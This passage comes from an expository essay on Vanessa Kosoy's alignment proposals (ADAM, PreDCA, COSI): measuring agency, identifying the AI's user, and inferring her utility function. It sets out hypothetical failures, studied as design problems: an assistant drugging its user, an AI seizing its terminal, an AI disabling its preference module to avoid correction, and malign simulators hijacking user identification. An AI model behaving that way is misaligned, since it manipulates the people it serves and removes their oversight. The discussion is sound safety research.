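|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random list of a million binary actions | It wants to follow this list | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The same list | It is indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A forager's policy of 10,000 bits | She wants to follow exactly this policy | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| The same forager | She wants food and safety | 9,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |

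The utility function in the first row makes every policy look perfect, but it no longer helps, because describing it takes as many bits as describing the policy. Total indifference takes few bits to describe, but every policy does equally well by it, including the simplest one, so it doesn't help either. There is a better explanation for the forager, because a short description of what she wants accounts for a lot of behaviour that a simpler policy couldn't match. Her score is at least 7,000 bits.

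Kosoy says that four properties of ADAM are easy to check.

- AIXI's score is infinite. If no computable policy does as well as AIXI, there is no finite program length to put in the first term.
- A computable policy scores at most about K(π). It does as well as itself, so the first term can't exceed K(π). Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in the description of π that contribute to its agency.
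- For every number n, some computable policy scores at least n, with nearly all of its bits contributing.
- Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant.

The first of these needs a qualification, because if the utility function depends only on a finite number of steps, the best policy has a finite description and a finite score. In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader also constructed utility functions for which, on plausible assumptions about the prior, AIXI takes the same action forever. That policy takes only a few bits to describe, so its score is close to zero even though it is optimal.

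To see why the third property holds, we take a utility function whose optimum no program reaches and set a target just below that optimum. Let π be the simplest policy that meets the target. Any policy that does as well as π also meets the target, so it can't be simpler than π. The score of π is therefore at least K(π) minus the fixed length of the explanation. As we move the target closer to the optimum, K(π) grows without limit.

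The last property fixes a defect in Legg and Hutter's measure. Their score depends on one fixed machine, but in ADAM the agent's machine is part of the explanation, and the only fixed machine is the one that measures lengths. The constant isn't always small, though. If lengths can differ by 2,000 bits between two reasonable reference machines, a difference of a few hundred bits between two programs on the list isn't meaningful. ADAM can reliably separate Ruth from her thermostat only if the gap between them is much larger than the difference between reference machines.

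Kosoy also considers two variants. One replaces the first term with the 2021 measure, which counts all the policies that do as well as π, not just the simplest. Suppose the simplest policies that do as well as π take 30 bits each, and there are 1,024 of them. ADAM uses 30 for the first term. A random draw hits one of the 1,024 with a probability of 2¹⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, so the variant uses 20. The other variant averages over random utility functions and machines instead of looking for the best one. Whether either variant differs from ADAM by more than a constant is an open question. Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM because she knows that its high-scoring policies can use nearly all their bits, and doesn't know this for the variants.

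All three are purely behavioural. An enormous table that listed Ruth's response to every possible history would get exactly her score, because ADAM sees only the policy and has no access to how a program arrives at it. (This changes for agents with an internal computer, where the policy includes what the agent chooses to calculate.)

### Thermostats and noise

Thermostats are the easy case. Suppose Ruth's thermostat has two internal states, heating and idle, and distinguishes readings below 19 degrees, above 21, and in between. Its policy fits in a table with 2 × 3 = 6 entries. Each entry needs one bit for the next state and one for the action, so the table takes 12 bits. Whatever goal we attribute to the thermostat, its agency is at most 12 bits plus a constant, and a rock's is even lower.

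A machine with n states has a table whose length grows like n log n, which limits its score. With 1,024 states, three readings and two actions, the limit is 3,072 × 11 = 33,792 bits. Nobody knows whether any machine comes close to its limit. Kosoy asks whether there are arbitrarily large machines whose score grows at least in proportion to n.

A reader suggested in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the true limit is tiny. A short program could try every machine up to a certain size, find the one that best serves U, and imitate it. The short program would then do as well as a very large machine, so the limit would grow more slowly than any computable function. Kosoy replied that no program can make this comparison, because the expected utilities involve the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable. A program could approximate them if it contained some digits of Chaitin's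 constant (the uncomputable probability that a random program halts), but those digits would make it longer. The reader accepted this, so the question remains open.

Noise is harder to exclude. A list of a million coin tosses has a K of about a million, so the limit of K(π) is too loose to be useful. Most such lists ought to score close to zero, but some utility function might fit one of them well by chance. A rough count suggests this won't be a problem. There are about a thousand utility functions with ten-bit descriptions, and a random policy will probably rank in the top thousandth on one of them by luck. That adds ten bits to its score, but the ten-bit penalty for the utility function cancels them.

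Kosoy conjectures that this works in general. Let ϖ be any computable procedure that turns an endless series of fair coin tosses r into a policy. Then

average over r of ADAM(ϖ(r)) ≤ K(ϖ) + a constant.

So randomness shouldn't, on average, add agency beyond what the procedure's description contains. Without coin tosses, a policy's score provably can't be much higher than the length of the program that produces it. A 500-bit program, for example, can't produce a policy with a K much above 500, and the score can't exceed K by more than a constant.

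Even if someone proves the conjecture, false positives remain possible because it limits only the average score. If a procedure of 500 bits produces policies with an average score of 500, up to 1% of them could still score 50,000. A universe runs an immense number of processes with some randomness in them, so 1% would be a lot of spurious agents. COSI would be safer with a stronger result, in which every extra bit of score halved the probability of reaching that score. Otherwise, it must rely on the next step, the search for the user, to exclude the spurious agents.

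### Brute force and real skill

Another objection is that some agents score too low. One example is a chess master who built her skill over thousands of hours of play. The rules of chess and the goal of winning have a short description, and so does a program that searches every possible continuation to the end of the game. The program would take absurdly long to choose a move, but K measures only a program's length, not its running time. The program therefore counts as a simple policy that plays at least as well as the master, so her chess skill adds almost nothing to her score under ADAM.

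A reader made the general argument in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Consider a program that approximates AIXI for a utility function Û. It consists of a general search algorithm of C bits, a description of Û, and a number that determines how thorough the search is. That number can be astronomically large and still have a short description, of about log k bits, if we generate it from a small number k with a very fast-growing function. The program's length is then about

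C + K(Û) + log k.

If the best explanation of its behaviour is roughly as complex as Û, the score after subtracting the explanation's length is at most about 2C + log k. If the best explanation is much simpler, the same search algorithm aimed at the simpler goal should do at least as well, and the score is even lower. With C = 1,000 and k = 1,024, the limit is 2,010 bits, even if Û takes a million bits to describe. The reader called this argument heuristic because it assumes that a search aimed at a goal serves that goal at least as well as a search aimed at something else. But exceptions would be strange, and a measure that worked only because of them would be disappointing.

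This is consistent with the existence of policies that score as high as we like. Their bits have to encode something that no short program could work out in any amount of time, such as the digits of Chaitin's constant. By contrast, most of what Ruth knows is useful because she has no time to work it out from first principles, and little of it counts toward her score if the measure ignores time.

Kosoy's conjecture about random policies would have a similar effect if it is true. We can think of evolution as a procedure that applies the laws of physics to random numbers until an organism of a certain kind appears. If that procedure has a short description, the average organism it produces can't have a high score.

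Kosoy agreed with the reader and said she was already well aware of the problem. She expects the current ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a complexity measure that accounts for computing time, so the search program would no longer count as a simple rival to the chess master. She has suggested candidates for such a measure, but it isn't clear that the four properties would still hold. The thermostat would presumably still score low, because its table is short and quick to use. Ruth's score might rise a great deal, which COSI needs.

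### Whether agency depends on a frame

ADAM assumes that a program has a certain amount of agency, at least up to a constant. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency depends on arbitrary choices. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle about whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. On the definition they use, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires an arbitrary choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work.

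ADAM answers Abel and colleagues' point about goals better than their other points. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need an extra principle, such as Occam's razor, to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that this principle is part of the frame. ADAM contains such a principle. The rock's score is tiny under every explanation, and no policy gains anything under the zero reward function. ADAM does choose a frame by writing this principle into its formula, but after that, the choice of reference machine changes the score by at most a constant. The verdict is therefore no longer arbitrary, at least for programs with very high scores.

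Abel and colleagues mention a similar way to choose between frames. Dennett held that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, and they suggest turning that into a formal rule about predictive or explanatory power. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) also treats agency as a modelling strategy, a form of compression that people choose because it predicts well in a particular context. ADAM is a compression test too, but it ignores context. An engineer can treat a thermostat as an agent only when that helps, but the AI in COSI has to reach one verdict, using a rule its designers choose in advance.

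A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense that its rule changes. This ambiguity causes little trouble for ADAM, which has no separate condition for adaptivity. Responding to observations raises the score only if it serves the supposed goal better than simpler policies can.

The condition that an agent must be the source of its actions is less straightforward. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball, though we could say that the wall performs the action of falling. Abel and colleagues discuss a test from *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, that looks for agents in a causal model, i.e. a set of variables with a record of which ones influence which. Kenton and co-authors state that the result depends on the choice of variables, so the test may find an agent with one set and none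 with another in the same situation.

COSI begins with the programs supplied by the bridge transform, rather than a list of causal variables, and scores them with ADAM. The wall wouldn't count as an agent, because "fall when hit" is a very short policy. But each hypothesis still describes the world in its own physical variables. If those variables are too coarse, the conservative bridge transform can miss a program, as in the hidden-coin example, and ADAM then can't score it.

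The argument is most damaging when applied to the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of what she acts and perceives with or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. Their machine learning example is a neural network that processes an agent's observations. We can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and this choice can change even the optimal policy.

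ADAM scores a policy whose observations and actions are already fixed, so it doesn't determine where an agent ends and its environment begins. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether a human's inputs and outputs are at the retina and muscles, the surface of the brain, or the surface of the cortex. She also asks whether a person's inner monologue belongs to them. She proposes using the bridge transform to supply the candidates and ADAM to determine which of them are agents, though she says she doesn't know how this would turn out for humans.

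Several candidates will probably pass. Ruth from retina to muscles is a policy, and so are Ruth with her walking stick and Ruth's cortex alone. If one of them scores very high, the others probably do too, and ADAM has no rule for choosing between them. These overlapping agents may want much the same things, in which case choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But COSI discards any hypothesis in which it finds more than one user, so it could reject the true description of Ruth's house because it counts these overlapping agents as separate users.

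## Finding the user among the agents

ADAM gives the AI a list of every agent in a hypothetical world, including Ruth, her brother, the neighbour's dog, other AIs, and people who died centuries ago. The list has no names or numbers, so the AI can't pick out Ruth with a 33-bit number, which would be enough if everyone alive were numbered (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). Coordinates wouldn't help either, because Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis describe the physical world in its own terms, so a latitude that makes sense in one hypothesis may mean nothing in another.

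The AI's source code is the same in every hypothesis, so the formula can refer to the AI and describe the user by her relation to it. The difficulty is finding a relation to the AI that only Ruth has.

### Agents that could have prevented the AI

PreDCA looked for the user among the AI's precursors. Under a hypothesis Θ, an agent H is a precursor of the AI G if there is a policy σ such that, if H followed σ, the world would never run G's source code. Ruth is a precursor of her assistant because she could have left it in its box. So are the engineer who wrote its software and the driver who delivered it. They needn't have intended anything, because the definition depends only on what they could have done. The engineer's great-grandmother is also a precursor, since under some policies she has no children. Kosoy notes that a protocol of this kind might end up assisting any human who ever lived,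 and maybe some hominids.

The test excludes anything the assistant creates. Suppose the assistant may one day write a program that plans Ruth's meals. The assistant doesn't fix its own policy when it lists the programs in the world, so the hypothesis still allows histories in which it never writes the planner. The planner therefore isn't on the list, and the assistant never considers it as a precursor. Without this exclusion, an AI that served a combination of its precursors could outweigh Ruth by building a million agents that are easy to please. A different AI that another firm switches on next year may well be on the list, but it fails the test because nothing it does can stop the assistant from having existed.

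However, the test can fail when a hypothesis is too definite about the AI's origin. To impose a condition on a hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism, we normally keep only the parts in which the condition holds. Suppose a hypothesis allows two histories: Ruth presses the switch and the assistant runs, or she doesn't press it and the assistant doesn't run. If we impose "Ruth doesn't press it", only the second history remains, so Ruth is a precursor. But a more detailed hypothesis may already imply that she presses the switch. Imposing the opposite then leaves only the weighting that is zero everywhere, and Kosoy says it isn't clear what to do with that. She calls conditions imposed in this way "hard counterfactuals". They make sense only for matters that the hypothesis leaves open. An agent can safely assume that its own next action is open, but not that Ruth's past actions are.

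A hypothesis that leaves it entirely open whether Ruth presses the switch has a different problem. The AI judges its policies by the worst case, which may be that it never existed. No policy can improve on that case, so the hypothesis has no effect on what the AI does. Kosoy thinks the true hypothesis may avoid both problems, because people decide whether to build an AI based on what they expect it to do. If Ruth would have sent back an assistant that she expected to wreck her kitchen, her decision depends on the assistant's policy. The hypothesis allows both outcomes, and a good policy ensures that the assistant exists.

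In case that isn't enough, Kosoy suggests also testing less detailed versions, or coarsenings, of each hypothesis Θ, which allow everything that Θ allows and more. "Ruth presses the switch" might become "Ruth presses the switch or doesn't, and the assistant runs only if she does", and the test works again. The coarsening mustn't be much more complex to describe than Θ. Otherwise everyone would qualify as a precursor, because we could always add a history in which, say, a fisherman in Peru whistles a certain tune and the assistant never runs. Kosoy later proposed using all the coarsenings of Θ in the simplicity prior, where contrived ones have little weight. How much weight it takes to make somebody a precursor is still undecided.

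Kosoy has also sketched a method that applies the bridge transform twice. The first application finds which programs the world runs, and the second finds which programs that result depends on. Ruth's program would appear in the second result if a different output from it would have kept the world from running the assistant. There are two ways to connect the applications, and Kosoy wasn't sure which is correct.

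### Sorting the precursors

PreDCA sorts the precursors into benign, irrelevant and malign ones. It counts humans as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant if they belong to the ordinary history of the AI. A dog that could have chewed through the assistant's cable, for example, is irrelevant. A malign precursor suggests a malign simulation hypothesis, in which the AI lives in a simulation run by agents who want to steer it. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Under each remaining hypothesis, the AI works out a combination of the human precursors' utility functions.

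The classifier could use an agent's score on g, the amount of computing power it has, a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. It doesn't have to recognise every malign agent, as long as most malign simulation hypotheses, by weight, contain at least one precursor that it recognises as malign. But Kosoy had no concrete plan for building even this, and said that it would take knowledge from outside computer science. Mistakes here could be permanent because, Kosoy says, once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people, it will defer to them only as far as the utility function it has inferred for them requires.

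*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a model of human cognition wouldn't help much. The AI has to search an enormous number of hypotheses, and the attackers in some of them will resemble humans as closely as the search allows, so the model would have to be very precise to exclude them. The model also couldn't use facts about human bodies, because the AI would first have to recognise a body under every possible physics. The objection is strong because a classifier loose enough to accept every real human, including infants and people with unusual brains, would also accept many imitations.

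### Timing and information

Even with a perfect classifier, PreDCA as described so far would make the assistant serve a large part of humanity, mostly people who have already died. Kosoy therefore proposed a way to single out the user, which would also leave less for the classifier to do.

The proposal uses causal cones, by analogy with physics, where the future light cone of an event contains everything a signal from the event can reach. The future cone of the AI's origin contains every point in another agent's life that the AI can affect. The past cone of a time t contains every point that can affect the AI by time t. An agent whose life passes through both cones at once can receive something from the AI and send something back before t. If Ruth reads the first line on the screen and frowns at the camera, the round trip might take two seconds. If her brother next door hears the assistant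 through the wall and comes round to complain, it takes a minute. A reply from a planet four light years away takes at least eight years. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the shortest round trip.

To find out whether it can affect a given point in Ruth's life, the AI considers what would happen if it acted at random. It then calculates the mutual information between its actions A and her observations O:

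I(A; O) = Σ P(a, o) · log₂ [P(a, o) / (P(a) · P(o))],

where the sum covers all pairs of an action a and an observation o. This is the number of bits that her observations reveal, on average, about the AI's actions. The actions must be random because the AI's ordinary actions depend on what it sees. If the assistant says good morning at sunrise, its greeting is related to what everyone in the street observes, although it causes none of it. Doctors assign treatments at random in clinical trials for the same reason. The AI does the calculation inside its hypothesis, so it never has to show Ruth any gibberish.

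Suppose the assistant puts eight random bits on its screen. There are 256 equally likely patterns, and Ruth, who reads all eight bits, observes something different for each one, so the mutual information is log₂ 256 = 8 bits, the maximum. Her brother can't see the screen, but the assistant beeps if the first bit is 1. If he always hears correctly whether it beeped, he gets 1 bit. If the wall muffles the beep so that he is wrong 11% of the time, he gets about 0.5 bits.

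We also need to measure each person's influence on the AI. Suppose Ruth makes one of 16 gestures at random, and all 16 are distinguishable on camera. She then sends the assistant log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Her brother is next door, and nothing he does reaches the assistant within five seconds.

| Person | Bits received from the screen or speaker | Bits sent back within five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, reading everything | 8 | 4 |
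| Ruth, looking away for the last two bits | 6 | 4 |
| Brother, hearing a muffled beep | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brother, watching a copy of the screen next door | 8 | 0 |

The last row shows why the return direction matters. The return figure can't be as complete as the other one, because a camera doesn't record every nerve signal in Ruth's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests setting t so that only the user should have completed the round trip by then, and choosing the agent that still qualifies at the highest threshold of mutual information. If the same threshold applies in both directions, Ruth qualifies at thresholds up to 4 bits and her brother doesn't qualify at all.

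A full definition would need further choices. For example, FCR's hypotheses are sets of distributions, and two distributions in the same set can give different values of I.

### A room with a terminal

The outline in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* keeps the idea of closeness but does not use precursors. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who sees every character it puts on a terminal, while it watches her through a camera. Early in its history, the AI therefore has what Kosoy calls a "short and tight causal loop" with the user and with no other agent. The loop is short because a round trip takes little time, and tight because it carries a lot of information.

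Causation here is a relation between computations. One program's output can affect whether the world runs another program, or which input that program gets. For example, Ruth's program with "the screen shows 01101001" as its latest input and her program with "the screen shows 11101001" are different computations, and the assistant affects which one the world runs.

Identifying Ruth now depends in large part on how the engineers arrange the room. They can't put her name into the formula, but they can close the door so that a simple formula identifies her. They can also check that nobody else is there, which is much easier than checking a mathematical model of her brain.

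The restriction to early history is necessary because if the user were whoever sits at the terminal today, the AI could change its user by putting someone else there. It can't change who read its first hour of output. The formula must also exclude the AI itself, which receives its own output sooner than Ruth does. This is easy because the AI is the one program the formula can name.

### Why only the user's past counts

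Suppose the best dinner the assistant can cook scores 6 by Ruth's standards, but it could also slip her a drug that makes her score any dinner at 10. If its goal were to satisfy whatever Ruth wants at dinner time, it would choose the drug. COSI instead takes her utility function from the part of her life before the assistant could influence her. By that function, being drugged and fed plain rice might score −50, so the assistant would cook the dinner that scores 6.

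The causal test sets the cut-off at the earliest point in Ruth's life at which random actions by the AI would affect what she observes. Nothing the AI does can change what she wanted before then, so it gains nothing by altering her. It can still use her later behaviour as evidence about her earlier program.

But many programs may fit Ruth's past equally well, and Kosoy says that COSI needs a rule for choosing between equivalent ones, probably based on description complexity. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* gives a reason to think the rule will have to exclude many programs. The bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the world contains information about, but the world may not be running all of them. For example, one program tries to prove that a formal system is consistent by finding a model of it, while another tries to derive a contradiction. If one succeeds, the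 other can't. Even when only one is running, an AI that knows how they are related will conclude that a different output from either would change the world, so it counts both as running.

The same thing could happen to Ruth. Imagine a program that always returns the opposite of what her program returns, so it stays in when she would go out. To an AI that knows how the two programs are related, this anti-Ruth is in the same causal loop as Ruth. A complexity rule would favour Ruth only by the few bits needed to describe the reversal. The confusion might be harmless if the reversal cancels out when the AI infers a utility function, but nobody has shown that it does.

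Using only the past removes one reason to change Ruth, but it doesn't forbid changing her. If the earlier Ruth didn't mind becoming dependent on a machine, the assistant may let that happen. Using only the past also ignores her own changes of mind unless the earlier Ruth cared about them. If she stops eating meat at fifty after a lot of thought, an assistant she switched on at forty still acts on the values she had at forty. Many people want their later, considered opinions to count. If Ruth did at forty, her earlier utility function should favor respecting the new one, but this depends on the AI having inferred that preference correctly.

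### Ways to get the wrong agent

ADAM has no rule for choosing between Ruth's body, brain and cortex, but mutual information favours the outermost one, because processing a signal can't add information about its source. The eight bits reach Ruth's eyes before her cortex, so her eyes receive at least as much information about them. Likewise, Ruth together with her glasses scores at least as high as Ruth alone, and Ruth together with everything on her desk may score higher still. Choosing the agent with the highest mutual information therefore tends to favour larger agents, and tied candidates would still count as several users.

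Suppose we attach sensors to a person's muscles to show the AI where the boundary is. Kosoy also asks whether the AI would learn to refer to the muscles or to the sensors. COSI doesn't learn who the user is from examples like these, and a sensor alone has hardly any agency. But a person wearing sensors is another of the overlapping candidates for the user.

A second agent in the room causes a different problem. Kosoy warns that the engineers must set the ADAM threshold correctly and keep other agents out of the room, or they risk the AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's teleporter merges him with a housefly. Mutual information alone wouldn't exclude a cat on Ruth's lap. The cat can't read, but each of the 256 patterns makes a different image in its eyes, so it may get 8 bits too. A fly might even have a shorter round trip than Ruth, because it might react to the screen sooner.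 So the AI depends on the agency threshold to exclude animals. If the threshold is too low, the cat counts as a second user and the AI discards the true description of the room. A threshold that is too high excludes Ruth as well. A phone is harder to exclude than a cat, because its software might pass any threshold that Ruth can.

Kosoy leaves groups of users as an exercise for the reader. With five people around the screen, the AI could accept everyone above a threshold and combine their utility functions. But all of humanity can't gather around the screen, so this method can't make the AI serve everyone directly. PreDCA's precursors include far more people, but many of them are dead, and people born after the AI don't qualify. Kosoy speculates that the AI might solve the problem by facilitating cooperation among everyone who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. The cooperation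 would be superrational, meaning that people cooperate because they expect others who reason the same way to do so too. If that fails, other people's interests count only as far as Ruth cares about them.

The hardest case is a hypothesis that someone has designed so that the wrong agent passes as the user. Suppose the assistant considers that its camera images may come from a simulation whose operator reads everything on the screen and decides what the camera shows. The operator gets all 8 bits and completely controls the assistant's observations, so he may be in a tighter loop with it than the simulated Ruth is. He is also a precursor, since he could have chosen not to start the simulation. Kosoy acknowledged that a malign hypothesis might make a malign agent the user in a way like this, so she didn't think looking for the user would replace the search for malign agents.

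### Formulas, words and learned models

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a forum post from 2026, is sceptical of this whole approach. It argues that specifying with mathematical precision which human an AI should serve is "already nigh impossible", and challenges readers to write a formula for their favourite human. Defining her as the agent with access to a certain terminal might fail, because the machine could seize the terminal and become its own principal. The post also questions whether anyone can define "agent" in a way that fits people, who aren't perfectly rational. A clean definition may exist, but it would be very hard to be certain we had found it. The post says COSI rests on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question, and expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have solved the problem and build a superintelligence.

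COSI partly meets the challenge because its formula describes a position relative to the AI, where the engineers put Ruth, rather than Ruth herself. The formula therefore needn't get longer if the person is more complicated. Using the AI's early history also deals with the seized terminal. But neither point helps us define an agent or know that the formula is right. The overlapping agents and the anti-Ruth program show how a definition that looks reasonable can go wrong.

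QACI, a proposal by Tamsin Leake, also uses a mathematical description of the world to point to people. But these people then choose a function that scores the AI's possible actions, so the AI doesn't have to infer a utility function from anyone's policy.

The post's own view is that we can't write the definition down and must have the machine learn it, as engineers do with cat detectors. But learning a person's preferences is much harder than learning to recognize a cat in a picture. A system may have to become quite competent before it can learn them, and by then it may also be able to interfere with its training. The order in which it gains these abilities therefore matters.

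In a comment on *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a reader suggested that language models make the problem easier because they already understand human languages, and a reference in words is far shorter than a formula. For example, a good language model can identify what kind of thing "the woman who lives at number 12" refers to. The reader said that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, is based on the same idea. Another participant agreed that the approach could be useful, but warned that reinforcement learning may gradually change the model's language into one better suited to getting reward. The words "what Ruth wants" might stay the same while their effect on the model's behaviour changed. A formula can't drift in this way, but somebody has to write it correctly at the start.

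*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which came out of a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, combines the two approaches. It adapts PreDCA's mathematical definition of an agent and its goals, and applies it to a neural network's learned model of the world. The proposal assumes that the first very capable AI will resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plans using a learned model of its environment.

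1. They train the world model only to predict observations.
2. An "operator recognition" program and an "Agentometer" search the model for the user, called the operator, and return a probability distribution over the policies that she might be following.
3. A "Utiliscope" turns this into a distribution over her possible utility functions, favouring simple ones that her policy serves well.
4. When the result is good enough, the engineers add a search program that chooses actions by the value of their predicted consequences.

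PreDCA applies its definitions to every hypothesis in a universal prior, whereas this system would have a single learned model that improves over time. It would also recognise the operator with a fairly simple classifier instead of by working out who could have prevented the AI. The proposal admits that the Agentometer might find things with simpler goals and higher scores than a human, such as chess programs or evolution, so the classifier would have to be very robust. It also notes that PreDCA's classifier has less to do because PreDCA also searches for precursors.

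A more basic problem with step 2 is that nobody knows how to list the computations inside a neural network. FCR has the bridge transform for this, but the transform needs a hypothesis about programs and physical states, and a trained network consists of numbers. One commenter considered searching through parts of the network, or pairs of regions in the space of its internal states, but wasn't sure either would work. Another idea was to design the network so that it has to represent agents in a form people can find. Finding a part of the network that becomes active when Ruth is on camera isn't enough, because the system must also be able to replace the operator's policy with another and calculate what would follow.

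One reader asked why the proposal needed so much mathematics. If the Agentometer worked, the reader argued, we could see which set of preferences became active in the model while the AI was talking to the operator, and point to that set. A contributor replied that they expected operator recognition to work roughly this way. The mathematical measure was supposed to keep working even if the AI came to represent people in a way that no human would recognise, because it measures how well a computation achieves goals, regardless of its structure.

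Another reader worried about separating the utility function from the world model. In the coffee and tea example, the assistant is 70% sure that Ruth prefers coffee, and the average scores are 7 for coffee and 5.8 for tea. An assistant that maximises these averages has no reason to ask her, because it would still value a cup of tea at 5.8 after she had said she wanted one. It expects asking to bring 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5.8 − 1 = 5.64, where the 1 is the penalty for interrupting her. This is less than the 7 for coffee, so it serves coffee without asking. It would even have a reason to disable the Utiliscope, since a later correction would make it act against the averages it is maximising now. COSI avoids this because it counts each possible Ruth's utility only within her own hypothesis.

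The contributors tested the inference on a very small example, with short lists of possible policies, utility functions and environments, and an agent that stood outside its world. They didn't test it on a neural network. Three of them added updates at the end of *Finding Goals in the World Model*, and all three had come to see larger obstacles. One now thought the main problem was that learned parts of the system might develop their own goals. He also wrote that the key difficulty in implementing the approach was finding agents in the world model and replacing them with counterfactual ones. He said he now understood much better why Kosoy had started with infra-Bayesian physicalism.

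## Inferring the user's utility function from their policy

Suppose the AI has found the right program and so knows what Ruth would do after every possible history. It still has to work out what she wants. As the example of the rock in her garden showed, every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. If the AI inferred such a function for Ruth, it would conclude that she wants to do whatever she does, mistakes included, and it would have nothing to improve. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the AI already knows her whole policy.

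### One policy, many goals

Mindermann and Armstrong's 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* formalizes this difficulty as a theorem. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the person's skill and biases. The person's policy is π = p(R). An AI that knows π has to recover both R and p, but any pair that produces π fits the evidence perfectly.

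Every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any R, we can choose the planner p that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. So if we assume nothing about the planner, Ruth's policy doesn't rule out any reward function. Say she loses a game of chess to her brother. She may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and chosen her moves accordingly, or moved the pieces out of habit without caring about the result.

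Two other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning matter less. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change her preferences. If two of her goals never conflict in one environment, we can learn how she ranks them by watching her in environments where they do, provided she acts optimally. If we don't know how rational she is, more environments may not help, because a different planner can explain whatever she does there.

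The AI can't play safe either. The regret of a policy is the difference between its expected return and the best possible one, and for any policy π that the AI might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Some reward function compatible with Ruth's behaviour gives the AI's policy at least half the largest possible regret, where regret is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst returns, say +10 and −10. Ruth's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R. If the AI's policy returns 4 under R, its regret is 6. Under −R, the same policy returns −4 when 10 was possible, so its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

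### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong show that choosing the simplest planner-reward pair, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, isn't enough to identify the user's reward function. Any pair that returns the policy π contains all the information in π, because applying the planner to the reward function produces π. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Short programs can build three useless pairs from π, so these pairs are close to the minimum possible complexity.

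- The planner returns π whatever the reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. Ruth wants nothing.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for following π and 0 for anything else. Everything Ruth does is perfect.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for following π and 0 for anything else. Everything Ruth does is the worst thing she could do.

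We can reverse the sign of Ruth's reward function and pair it with a planner that reverses the sign back before planning. This pair produces the same policy as the true pair and takes only a few more bits to describe. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who tries to win at chess from one who wants to lose and systematically acts against her own wishes. An AI that chose the wrong pair would work against Ruth in everything.

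All this depends on the language in which we measure complexity, since somebody could design one in which the description of the true pair is just "0". Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or searching for the highest reward add at most a few bits. This is a mild assumption, since ordinary programming languages seem to qualify.

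They also conjecture informally that the true pair is considerably more complex than the useless ones. The true pair has to separate Ruth's mistakes from her preferences in every situation, and they argue that this requires information that π doesn't contain. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify how much of each price is bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So somebody who writes down a "reasonable" pair adds information about their own culture and opinions. The conjecture seems plausible, but the AI has a problem even if it's false, because if the pairs were equally complex, the AI would still have no reason to choose the true one.

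Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. It can't learn these from observation alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

### Counting bits

Kosoy takes the 2018 argument to mean that inferring a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible, and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she argues the opposite. Her answer is the comparison behind ADAM, in which a goal must account for more bits of a policy than it takes to describe. To simplify the problem, she first supposes that the AI knows Ruth's prior, ζ. Each candidate utility function then gets the score

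min K(π′) − K(U),

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as Ruth's by U, given the beliefs ζ. The AI infers the functions with the highest score, or close to it.

Suppose Ruth plays chess well but not perfectly, and her policy takes 100 bits to describe. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate goal | Bits it earns | Bits it costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow exactly this policy | 100 | 100 | 0 |
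| Win at chess | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Lose at chess | 2 | 21 | −19 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid following this policy | 0 | 101 | −101 |

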